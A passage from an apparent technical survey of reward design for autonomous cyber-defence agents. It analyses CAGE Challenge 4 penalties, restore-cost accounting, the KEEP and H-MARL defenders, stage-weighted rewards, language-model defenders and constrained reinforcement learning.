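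The paper defines the goal of defence as a system that keeps meeting its users' needs while its machines remain uncompromised. The sparse positive reward covers only whether the machines are uncompromised. A designer could cover both parts by giving a point only when no machine is compromised and every simulated user's request succeeds. That would discourage needless wiping without a separate penalty for each action, but it would treat one failed request the same as a complete outage. In a busy network, successful steps might also be too rare for the defender to learn from. Bates and colleagues didn't test such a reward.

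The researchers are cautious about how far their findings extend, because real attackers don't take turns and the score relies on counts available only in a simulator. They say sparse rewards may work well here partly because episodes begin with a clean network, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are always better.

Adding a bonus for a further goal can also stop working as the network grows. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, rewarded defenders in a modified CAGE 2 for protecting particular servers. With 16 machines, the defenders chose a suitable action in about 91% of steps, but at the largest sizes, up to 61 machines, they almost stopped protecting those servers. Adjusting the trained policy while it ran worked better. The researchers mixed its action probabilities with those of a second policy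 that favoured the chosen goal:

π = (1 − α)π_RL + απ_goal

With α at 1, the second policy had full control. It chose suitable actions at nearly every step in networks of all four sizes, but the defender lost more points under the original reward. An operator can change α without retraining. The researchers measured availability, one of the goals, by the attacks the defender prevented or repaired, and did not count the work its own actions interrupted.

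O'Driscoll and Hagen (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, account for that interruption more directly. They built a simple game with two separate objectives, defending the network and keeping its users' critical functions running. They then trained defenders with two algorithms designed to handle several objectives. With separate scores, an organisation can see how much service a defender gives up for extra security.

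## Blocked zones and wiped machines in CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 combines the harm done by the attacker and the defender in a single score, but it measures the defender's share more directly than CAGE 2 did. CAGE 2 gave a fixed penalty for restoring a machine and did not take users into account. In CAGE 4, simulated users try to work throughout the episode, and the defenders lose points when that work fails, whether the cause is an attack, a blocked connection or a machine being reinstalled. The challenge runs entirely in the CybORG simulator.

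### The network, the users and the mission

Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, explain that they designed the challenge to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to work as a team. The rules, published as TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* (TTCP is the five-country research collaboration behind the series), describe a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Its network has four parts:

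- Headquarters has three zones, for public access, administration and offices. One defender protects all three.
- Deployed network A has a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defender each.
- Deployed network B has the same layout, with two more defenders.
- The contractor network has no defender. The attacker starts there and always keeps a foothold.

Each defended zone contains 4 to 16 machines, and the number changes between episodes, which last 500 steps each. Each defender observes only its own zone or zones, but all five receive the same reward, so a defender can lose points for a mistake made in another zone.

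Every machine has a simulated user, who works locally, tries to reach a server or does nothing. About 1% of the users' actions set off a false alert. Users also occasionally let the attacker in, for example by opening a phishing email.

Each of the mission's three phases has a policy on which zones may communicate. In Phase 1, most zones may connect to each other, but each operational zone may connect only to its own restricted zone. In Phase 2A, Operational Zone A disconnects from all other zones, and Restricted Zone A may connect only to headquarters. In Phase 2B, the same restrictions apply to network B instead. Users attempt only the connections that the current policy allows.

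Analysing a machine or deploying a decoy takes a defender two steps, removing malicious programs takes three, and restoring a machine takes five. A defender can also block all traffic between its own zone and another, or allow it again, in one step. Its observation shows which zones it has blocked and which it should block under the policy.

### The published penalties

TTCP's tables give three penalties for each zone. The first applies when a user's local work fails, the second when a user can't reach a service, and the third when the attacker disrupts a service or a user connects to a compromised one. The table lists the points lost in that order.

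| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

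The penalties are highest in an operational zone during its own mission. The team then loses as many points when a user there can't work as when an attack succeeds. If a defender restores a machine in that zone and the machine's user tries to work in all five steps, the team loses 50 points. It would lose 5 for the same restore at headquarters. These varying penalties measure disruption better than a flat penalty would, because they depend on whose work stops and when.

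A failed connection in Restricted Zone A carries a 3-point penalty when network B's mission is active, but a failed connection in Restricted Zone B carries only a 1-point penalty when network A's mission is active, although the two networks have the same layout. TTCP gives no reason for the difference.

### A block that stops the attacker and cuts off users

Blocking traffic carries no penalty of its own. The team loses points only when a user tries to use the blocked route.

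Suppose that in Phase 1 the attacker controls a server in Restricted Zone A and starts to probe Restricted Zone B. Zone B's defender can't clean a machine in Zone A, but it can block all traffic between the two zones. Over the next 100 steps, users in the two zones try to reach each other 40 times. Every attempt fails, and the team loses 3 points each time, or 120 in total. Without the block, the attacker would have entered Zone B, carried out 30 successful attacks there and made users' local work fail 20 times. These would have lost the team 1 point each, or 50 in total. The block keeps the attacker out of Zone B but more than doubles the loss. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent more than three of these one-point penalties for each connection it breaks.

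In Phase 2A the policy already forbids traffic between these two zones, so no user attempts it. The same block then saves 50 points and takes the defender only one step. A defender that learned always to block this traffic, or never to block it, would choose wrongly in one of the two phases.

Restoring the compromised server would usually be better than the block in Phase 1. If six connections to it failed during the five steps, the penalty would be 18 points instead of 120. But Zone A's defender would first have to work out which machine to restore, whereas Zone B's defender only has to know where the probes come from.

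Blocks that are no longer needed can also do harm, as GitHub's forgotten rules did. When Phase 2A ends, users are again allowed to connect between Restricted Zone A and Operational Zone A. If a defender leaves that route blocked, it loses either 1 or 3 points for each failed connection. The published rules don't specify which zone's penalty applies.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), which describes one of the best-known CAGE 4 defenders, leaves traffic blocking out of most of its experiments because blocking stops users from reaching services and prevents few attacks. The simulated attackers mostly stay within their own zones, and phishing can start an intrusion inside a zone whatever its firewall blocks. A version of the defender that blocked traffic at random in a quarter of the steps without signs of compromise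 became unstable in training, while a version that learned when to block stabilized.

### The two reference defenders

Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, because these are the two with published code and trained policies.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) presents the method behind KEEP. Most learned defenders receive a fixed list of machines, so a policy trained on ten machines can't handle an eleventh. KEEP receives a graph in which machines are points and their connections are lines. A neural network combines each machine's data with that of its neighbours, and the policy then scores every possible action on every machine. When the computer network gains a machine, the policy scores a few more actions without retraining. King and colleagues call KEEP the best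 CAGE 4 policy not based on hand-written rules. It came fifth of 14 on the competition's leaderboard.

H-MARL Expert is only partly learned. It divides the work into investigating machines and recovering them, and a hand-written rule chooses recovery if a machine shows signs of compromise and investigation otherwise. Policies trained with PPO then choose the machine and the exact action. Singh and colleagues also trained H-MARL Meta, which learns when to investigate and when to recover. It lost about 182 points per episode, compared with 130 for H-MARL Expert.

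Singh and colleagues counted how often each defender recovered a clean machine, by removal or restore. H-MARL Meta and an ordinary PPO defender had almost identical rewards (−181.62 and about −180), but the ordinary defender performed more than seven times as many unnecessary recoveries. 27% of its recoveries were justified, compared with 61% for H-MARL Meta. An organisation choosing between them by reward alone could easily have picked the one that interrupts people unnecessarily far more often.

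### The restore charge missing from the tables

Rice and colleagues reran both reference defenders and recorded what the simulator did at every step. KEEP averaged −191.34 over four sets of 100 episodes, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34. These results are close to the published scores of −193.68 and −129.53.

As in CAGE 2, each restore also carries a 1-point penalty, which is missing from TTCP's reward tables. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. But the reward already penalizes downtime through users' failed work, so it counts part of the same harm twice. An extra penalty could still be reasonable, because wiping a machine may destroy recent files and the penalties for failed work don't cover that loss, but nobody has explained why it should be 1 point.

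Agents trained through the challenge's standard software did experience the charge, because the simulator includes it in their reward. The people comparing their scores may not have known about it. It makes up a large part of the totals, here from one set of 100 episodes that both defenders faced:

| Per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |
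| Restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.3 |
| Everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.6 |

The penalty for restores makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. Nearly four fifths of H-MARL's lead over KEEP comes from restoring less often, and only a little comes from better protection of the users and the network. The gap would not necessarily shrink to 10.6 points if TTCP dropped the penalty, because defenders trained without it would probably behave differently.

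The "everything else" row still mixes attack damage with work the defender interrupted. The simulator has a function that should break the reward down by machine, but it fails with an error, and the standard evaluation record contains no rewards for individual steps. So the published scores can't show how much of KEEP's remaining 110 points the defender itself caused.

The missing restore penalty also makes results hard to compare. *HC-MARL* (2026), on another hierarchical defender, reports about 232 restores per episode in one set of trials and an average loss of 146 points in another. As Rice and colleagues point out, the penalty for 232 restores would alone exceed 146 points. Either the reported rewards exclude the penalty or the defender restored far less often in the scored runs.

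### How many restores hit a compromised machine

Precision is the share of a defender's actions that target a machine the attacker controls. Rice and colleagues measured it for KEEP by checking whether the attacker controlled each targeted machine just before the action finished.

| KEEP's action | Times per episode | Precision | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 77.1 | 45.6% | about 35 | about 42 |
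| Remove | 102.6 | 24.1% | about 25 | about 78 |

On average, the attacker held 18.9% of the machines the defenders protect, so choosing machines at random would give a precision of about 19%. The precision of KEEP's restores was more than twice that. Its removals were only slightly more precise than random choice, though a mistaken removal usually does less harm than a mistaken restore.

With 28 to 112 defended machines, 77 restores of five steps each put the average machine out of service for between 0.7% and 2.8% of the episode. That is far less downtime than the sparse-reward defender caused in MiniCAGE, but more than half of KEEP's downtime was unnecessary.

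The audit judges a restore when it finishes, several steps after KEEP chooses it. A sensible restore therefore counts as a mistake if the attacker has left by then, and a mistaken one counts as a success if an attacker has arrived. The audit probably also overstates how often removals succeed, because a removal can't evict an attacker who has administrator rights. Singh and colleagues count that case as a failure, but the audit couldn't identify it from its records.

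Rice and colleagues also measured precision under a second definition, which counts a restore as justified if the defender had seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. By this measure, 71.6% of KEEP's restores were justified, though the method may overstate the figure. Many of the restores that hit clean machines therefore followed an alert that was false or out of date. In related tests where a scripted supervisor assisted KEEP, the attacker held only about 28% of the machines with an outstanding alert. This is another example of the base-rate effect, which a better policy can only partly offset.

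*ACDZero* (2026), which proposes a rival defender, reports a precision of 61% for KEEP but does not define a justified recovery. KEEP's precision by the audit's first definition is 33.3% if restores and removals are combined, as Singh and colleagues do. H-MARL Expert scored 75.4% when Rice and colleagues ran H-MARL's own measuring script. The two scripts differ in detail, but such a large gap suggests that H-MARL's recoveries are much better targeted than KEEP's.

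### Why imprecise defence still pays

If all five defenders do nothing, the team loses an average of 6,592.68 points per episode, about 13 points per step. KEEP loses 191.34 points per episode, 97% less, even though most of its restores and removals are done on clean machines.

Errors in the penalties hardly affect this comparison. Doing nothing would be better only if each of the 42 unjustified restores did about 150 points more harm than the simulator counts.

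But doing nothing is very easy to beat in a simulator where the attacker is always present and nobody else responds. A real organisation would compare KEEP with its existing security staff, or with a defender that restores fewer machines. H-MARL Expert restored half as many machines as KEEP and lost less in total, so many of KEEP's restores were probably unnecessary for good protection.

Higher precision doesn't guarantee a better score either. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that could see which machines the attacker held and overrode KEEP whenever there was a compromised machine to restore. The precision of the restores rose from 45.6% to 65.2%, but the combined defence also restored machines more often, and its score was not clearly different from KEEP's. Training on this reward therefore gives a defender little reason to prefer fewer, more precise restores if more frequent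 ones protect the network equally well.

### Commands that do nothing but cost a point

The supervisor got that score only when it waited for each agent to finish its current action. When it sent its commands immediately, the score fell to −520.29, although the defenders carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes. The 327-point drop came from penalties for restores that never happened.

This is due to how the simulator handles time. When an agent starts a five-step restore, the simulator marks it as busy and ignores any command that arrives before the restore finishes. It doesn't save the command for later or report an error, and the log shows only that the agent slept. But the simulator bases the restore penalty on the commands it receives, not those it carries out, so an ignored restore still loses the team a point.

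Under TTCP's rules, agents are supposed to wait for their current action to finish, and the maintainers have confirmed that the simulator ignores extra commands by design. But the observation described in the rules doesn't show whether an agent is busy. The sample submission in the documentation by TTCP (2024) uses a standard wrapper, a layer of software between simulator and agent, that also omits this information. An agent that uses this wrapper has to track how long its own actions take.

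KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers wrote extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched that check off:

| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores sent to busy agents, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL took the same actions on the network at every step in both cases, yet its loss more than doubled. A penalty meant to represent disruption was being applied for disruption that never happened. With both checks off, the two defenders would be only 4.5 points apart.

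Language-model defenders can run into the same problem. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in charge of some or all of the CAGE 4 defenders and groups the explanations recorded for 499 actions in one episode by theme. In one group of 101, the model ordered an analysis even though its explanation mentioned that it was still setting up a decoy. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator ignores any such order until the decoy is ready. An ignored analysis doesn't lower the score, but a researcher who counted the model's commands would include analyses that never ran.

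### What this did to measurements of supervision

Rice and colleagues built their recording tools to study how much a human supervisor could help a learned defender. They started with a scripted supervisor, which ordered an agent to restore a machine when the attacker held it, then sent that agent no more commands for at least 32 steps. At first the supervisor sent commands without checking whether the agent was busy. The table shows how much the supervisor changed each defender's score.

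| Defender | Commands sent immediately | Commands held until the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −12.8 | +12.5 |
| H-MARL Expert | −24.3 | +3.3 |

H-MARL appeared to do worse when a supervisor with perfect information sent it correct advice immediately. Without the restore penalty, the supervisor's commands improved both H-MARL and KEEP by 22 to 38 points, whether they were sent immediately or held. The apparent harm came from the penalty, part of which was for restores that never ran. With the penalty included, the benefit is small even when commands are held. The benefit for H-MARL could easily be chance, and the evidence for KEEP is borderline.

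Lost commands mattered more against an attacker that Rice and colleagues designed to focus on disrupting services. Only 60.5% of the supervisor's commands to KEEP took effect, and 35.8% of those to H-MARL, whose agents were busy more of the time. Holding each command until an agent was free improved the scores by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. Before this correction, the researchers had concluded that H-MARL was much harder to supervise than KEEP, because the supervisor recovered 14% of the extra damage from this attacker with H-MARL and 49% with KEEP. When commands were held, it recovered 59% with H-MARL and 67% with KEEP, figures too close to tell apart with confidence.

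A human operator would face the same risk with any defender that ignores instructions without reporting an error. The operator might order a critical server restored and move on to something else while the attacker remained on the machine. Azure's engineers had a similar problem with the device that kept attracting traffic.

### How much the scores vary

KEEP picks its actions at random, using the probabilities its policy assigns. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not the ones KEEP uses, so the same policy gets a different score each time it is evaluated. Rice and colleagues estimate that 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes comes from these random choices and their consequences, and the rest from differences between the networks.

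An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. The leaderboard's first and second entries were 4.65 points apart, so their order could be due to chance if their scores vary as KEEP's do. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL is too large to be due to chance.

Small decisions about testing can affect the score more than the choice of defender does. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its loss rose from 187 to 552 points. They also repaired faults in KEEP's training program and then trained it from scratch three times, changing only the random numbers. The three copies lost about 190, 219 and 317 points.

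The choice of attacker makes the biggest difference. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting services, KEEP lost 1,116 points and H-MARL lost 843, about six times as many as before. The restore penalty made up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL's, so unnecessary restores would barely affect a ranking based on those scores. Rice and colleagues recommend publishing the number of restores a defender orders and the number it completes alongside its score. They also want the simulator to apply the penalty only to commands it accepts.

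## Prices that change with the attack, and prices set by a language model

In CAGE 4, the penalty for interrupted work depends on the zone and the phase of the mission. Other designers base the penalty for a disruptive action on how far the attack has progressed or on whether the target was really compromised. Some let a language model set the penalties.

### Weighting disruption by attack stage

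An intruder who is only scanning the network has done little harm, whereas one who is copying the customer database does more every minute. It therefore makes sense to accept more disruption late in an attack. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, built this idea into the reward for a defender trained with PPO:

R = αₖ × R_security − βₖ × λ × C(a)

Here k is the stage of the attack, from 0 (normal operation) to 6 (exfiltration, the theft of data). R_security is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage during the step, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the attacker advances. C(a) is the operational cost of action a, from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.1 scales all the costs down. The weights αₖ and βₖ determine how much security and disruption count at each stage.

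The paper lists costs for 29 actions. Baseline monitoring costs 0.01, blocking an address 0.20, isolating a machine 0.80 and rolling one back to an earlier snapshot 0.90. An action's cost is the same whichever machine the defender chooses.

Phan and colleagues write that β typically falls in the later stages, which would make containment cheaper. But the values they list rise:

| Stage | α | β | Points lost by isolating a machine | Chance of success needed |
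|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 14% |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Lateral movement | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 16% |
| Command and control | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Exfiltration | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 16% |

Isolating a machine loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.04 points during reconnaissance and 2.0 × 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.16 points during exfiltration. Security also counts four times as much during exfiltration, so the balance between security and the loss from isolation hardly changes. The last column shows this with a calculation that covers only the next step. It gives how likely isolation must be to improve the result by one level, for example by holding back an attacker who would otherwise have advanced, before it beats baseline monitoring.

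If the order of the six attack-stage values of β were reversed, the design would match the text's description. The defender would then need a 63% chance of success to isolate a machine during reconnaissance, but only 4% during exfiltration.

With the listed values, a defender could also score better over a long episode by letting an attack reach its final stage than by preventing it. When the stage stays the same, the defender earns half of α, which is 0.15 points per step on a clean network and 1 point per step while an attacker steals data.

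The trained defender apparently didn't exploit this. On an emulated network of six virtual machines, with a seventh for the attacker, it kept the attacker out of critical stages such as command and control in 84.7% of episodes. A version with every α and β set to 1 did so in 76.7%. That version also needs a 16% chance of success at every attack stage, so lower penalties for containment late in the attack can't explain the improvement, though the greater weight on later stages may. Phan and colleagues compare the total penalties for the defenders' actions but don't measure how much legitimate work those actions interrupted.

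### When the defender misjudges the stage

The defender has to estimate the stage from logs and alerts. DeepStage uses an estimator that Phan and Bauschert (2026) tested on recordings of staged attacks in *Learning the APT Kill Chain*. It classified 96% of five-minute windows correctly, and its estimate changed from one window to the next 12.5% of the time. Some of those changes matched real changes in the attack's stage, but at that rate the estimate would change about 36 times a day on a network monitored around the clock.

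If β ran in the opposite order, as the text implies, and isolating a server had a 10% chance of helping, the defender would leave the server connected during reconnaissance and isolate it during exfiltration. It could then cut off a backup server on weak evidence if it mistook a nightly backup for data theft, and it would wait for much stronger evidence while data left the network if it mistook real theft for reconnaissance. With the listed values, mistaking the stage barely changes the threshold, although the defender may still switch to actions it learned for the wrong stage.

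DeepStage reduces this risk by giving the policy a probability for each stage rather than only the most likely one. But the zero weight for normal operation could make false positives worse. The defender is meant to do nothing beyond baseline monitoring when it detects no attack. If it wrongly detects one and isolates a machine, and the reward uses the weights for the true stage, training doesn't penalize the mistake. The paper doesn't specify whether the weights follow the true stage or the estimated one.

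Mujtaba and colleagues adapt their mixed policy without estimating the attack's stage. The defender switches to the policy that protects critical servers once the attacker hits one of them, and returns to the ordinary policy when those servers are clean. It therefore always reacts at least one step late. This adaptive version chose a suitable action in about 52% of steps, compared with 51% for a fixed half-and-half mix of the two policies.

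### A separate penalty for isolating a clean machine

In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) make the price depend on whether the defender chose the right target. Their defender has two levels. A planner picks a part of the network to protect for the next five steps, and an executor then deploys a decoy there, isolates a machine or does nothing. They trained and tested it in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

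The reward has four parts:

r = −(attacker progress) + (defensive success) − (action cost) − (collateral disruption)

- Attacker progress loses 1 point for a sweep of the network, 2 for a port scan, 5 for discovery, 10 for moving to another machine, 20 for gaining higher privileges and 50 for disrupting the target service.
- Defensive success earns 15 points for diverting the attacker into a decoy or blocking a move, 10 for catching the attacker and 25 for protecting a critical asset.
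- Isolating a machine costs 1 point, plus 0.1 at each later step. A decoy costs only the 0.1 per step. These recurring costs can't exceed 1.5 points per step in total.
- Unnecessary disruption, such as isolating a clean machine, loses 10 points.

The penalty for collateral disruption makes a large difference. Suppose a suspicious machine may hold an attacker who is about to move to another one. Isolating the machine if it is compromised earns 15 points, avoids a loss of 10 and incurs a deduction of 1, for a gain of 24. Isolating a clean machine loses 11. Ignoring the small recurring deductions, isolation raises the expected score when the chance of compromise is above 31%. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 4%, so the defender would isolate machines on very weak evidence.

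Unlike a higher action cost, this penalty doesn't discourage correct isolations. But it is the same for a laptop and a server, and it applies when the defender isolates the machine, however long the machine stays offline. Because of the cap, once 15 machines or decoys are incurring recurring costs, keeping another machine isolated adds no further cost. None of the three actions reconnects a machine.

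Doppalapudi and colleagues then replaced one or both levels with language models that had not been trained for the task. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker reached another machine, and then the percentage in which it disrupted its target. The language model is Llama-3.3-70B.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained by reinforcement learning | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
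| Language-model planner, trained executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Both language models | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

With language models at both levels, the attacker reached about one new machine per 100-step episode, even on the largest network. The reinforcement-learning defender did much worse, even though the researchers had retrained it for each network size. But Llama-3.2-3B was about as bad as the trained defender on the largest network, and a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity did well with 15 machines but poorly with 1,010.

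The results don't show how many clean machines each defender isolated. This matters most for the language models, which don't learn from the reward and so can't learn restraint from the 10-point penalty. An executor that isolated machines at the slightest suspicion could also achieve very low attack figures. Each result comes from only 20 episodes with one random seed.

### Adding milder actions

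If isolation is the only way to contain an intruder, even a perfectly set penalty leaves the defender to choose between cutting off the machine and leaving the intruder uncontained. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Godin and colleagues, 2026) adds three actions. Its defender, ZT-AIR, can make a machine authenticate again, revoke its access to other machines, or restrict incoming connections to approved ones. In Cyberwheel, the researchers set a medium penalty for forcing reauthentication or revoking access and a low one for restricting connections, compared with a high one for isolation.

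On the 15-machine network, the attacker compromised fewer machines against ZT-AIR than against an otherwise similar defender that lacked these actions, and "operational impact" was 28% of that defender's level. ZT-AIR intervened more often but never isolated a machine.

However, Cyberwheel has no ordinary user traffic to observe, so its measure of operational impact is the average of the penalties that the researchers assigned to each action. A defender that prefers actions with low penalties will score well whether or not those penalties reflect the real disruption. If revoking a machine's access stops its user from working, much of the apparent reduction in disruption is not real.

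CAGE 4 is a better test because its simulated users can fail to do their work. There, ZT-AIR improved every security measure, but its disruption to users was only "comparably low" to that of the defender without the new actions. The milder actions therefore seem to have improved security with about the same disruption. This result depends on how the researchers modelled those actions. In their version of CAGE 4, revoking access removes all the attacker's sessions immediately, while a restore takes five steps. A real intruder may have installed malware that keeps running after the stolen password stops working.

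The researchers asked staff from a security operations centre about the costs. The staff considered the cost levels a reasonable ranking of how disruptive the actions are. They suggested also accounting for each device's importance, the services that depend on it and its user's role. They warned that one of the comparison defenders may have relied on decoys because of the cost assigned to them.

### Reward tables written by a language model

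Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, had Claude Sonnet 4 set the rewards. They gave it a description of Cyberwheel and reward tables written by human experts, then asked it to act as an expert in cyber operations and change the tables to make the defender more "proactive", or the attacker more aggressive or stealthy. After the first defender table gave large rewards for decoys, they asked for another that still penalized using them. They trained a defender with PPO on each of the nine combinations of defender and attacker tables.

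| Defender's action | Experts' table | Claude's first table | Claude's second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Deploy a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 per step | −5, then −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 per step | −10 |

The new tables changed the defender's behaviour. Against the standard attacker, the first table led to many more decoys than either of the others. Before the attacker first did serious damage, decoys made up 39.5% of this defender's actions when the attacker's steps were scored as aggressive and 35.1% when they were scored as stealthy. The second table had the opposite pattern, with 22.4% under aggressive scoring and 34.2% under stealthy scoring.

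The researchers measured how long the defender delayed that damage. The figures below are the number of steps that the attacker needed more than in 95% of episodes:

| Table for the attacker's steps | Experts' defender table | Claude's first table | Claude's second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest switching between defenders according to the type of attacker, but the table can't show which defender works best against a stealthy one. It compares nine ways of scoring a single scripted attacker, which behaved the same way throughout while only the points attached to its steps changed. Each figure also depends on the fastest two or three of 50 episodes, so differences of a few steps may be due to chance.

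The study doesn't report checking the numbers against real operating costs, and its procedure makes refinement by experts optional. It also didn't test a penalty for disruption, since the defender could only deploy decoys, remove them or do nothing. Claude's first table rewards the defender for placing a decoy whether or not it helps. A similar reward for isolation would encourage the defender to disconnect people even when that doesn't help. Human designers' numbers aren't necessarily better founded. The experts' table deducts 20 points for a decoy, while Doppalapudi and colleagues deduct 0.1 per step in the same simulator.

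*Ask the Expert* gives a language model much less influence. During training in the CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 simulators, the model periodically recommends an action for machines that the attacker has just compromised, and the defender earns a bonus of at most 0.01 points for choosing that action. If the model doesn't mention a newly compromised machine, the defender earns the full bonus for restoring it, the most disruptive option. But the penalty for one restore in CAGE 2 is 100 times the full bonus. In CAGE 2, the resulting defender lost 17.9 points per episode against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server, compared with 21.5 for ordinary PPO. The paper doesn't report how many machines either defender restored.

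### Language models as defenders

In 2025, Castro and colleagues found that language models did much worse than trained defenders in CAGE 4. A team using GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 2,547 points and took about 104 times as long to run as a team trained by reinforcement learning, which lost an average of 493. The strong results with Llama-3.3-70B a year later came from a different simulator, so the difference between the two studies isn't a direct measure of progress.

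Castro and colleagues examined one episode in which another language model avoided restoring machines. They think it may have done so because its instructions described how a restore disrupts users. The wording of instructions can therefore act as a penalty, but nobody can calculate its size in advance.

The information that a language model receives can matter even more. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to a live test network and recorded the actions they ordered without carrying them out. Given raw security logs, GPT-4o-mini ordered 469 actions. Only 3.8% were correct, and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered an isolation in each of 20 calls, and all were wrong. When software first condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious accounts, certificates and machines, GPT-4o-mini ordered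 four actions, all with the right target and none isolating a machine.

BlueSTAR's own score includes a deduction for isolating or restarting machines where the attacker isn't present:

R = P × M × (1 − 0.2D)

P falls as the attacker gains access, M falls as the attacker damages important systems, and D rises from 0 to 1 as unnecessary disruption increases. A defender that isolated every machine before the attacker arrived would score 0.8 if the important systems stayed undamaged. A defender that disrupted nobody but left the attacker with full privileges on one minor workstation would score about 0.67, assuming full privileges have a weight of 1.

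## Hard limits in place of prices: constraints and shields

Every reward function described so far penalises disruption, so the defender disrupts people whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty for isolating an organisation's login server is 50 points, and the defender estimates a 6% chance that isolating it will prevent a loss of 1,000 points. The expected gain is 60 points, so the defender isolates the server. A hard limit on isolating that server would prevent this however large the expected gain was.

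A hard limit sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero, which even a very large penalty may not do. A policy trained with PPO usually picks its actions at random, according to probabilities that can become tiny without reaching zero. If the policy has a 0.1% chance of isolating the login server at each step, it will do so at least once in about 39% of 500-step episodes.

Limits can also apply to a total or an average. Most of the evidence here comes from simulators and mathematical models, but one study used an emulated network.

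### A limit on average disruption

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, a cost, to the usual reward and sets a limit on its average:

maximise J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ B

J(π) is the long-run reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its average cost and B is the limit. For example, the cost could be the percentage of legitimate traffic that the defender blocks, with B set at 2%.

Most training algorithms can maximise only one number, so designers usually convert the limit into a price that changes during training. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The defender maximises

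J(π) − λ[J_c(π) − B]

and after each batch of episodes the training program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[measured cost − B])

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the defender exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it stays under.

Suppose the defender can learn one of three policies, and η is 0.2:

| Policy | Legitimate traffic blocked | Security score | Score minus cost at λ = 3.6 |
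|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 60 | 58.2 |
| Moderate | 2% | 80 | 72.8 |
| Aggressive | 8% | 95 | 66.2 |

At first λ is 0 and the aggressive policy scores best. It blocks 8%, which is 6 percentage points over the limit of 2%, so λ rises by 1.2 after each batch. The aggressive policy is still slightly ahead when λ is 2.4, but the moderate policy scores best at 3.6. The moderate policy blocks exactly 2%, so λ stops changing. A designer who had guessed a fixed λ of 2 would have ended up with the aggressive policy.

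The advantage is that a manager can probably say how much blocked traffic is tolerable, but not how many points it is worth. However, the multiplier usually stops changing when training ends, and nothing in the finished policy enforces the limit. If real attacks are more frequent than simulated ones, the policy may block far more than 2%.

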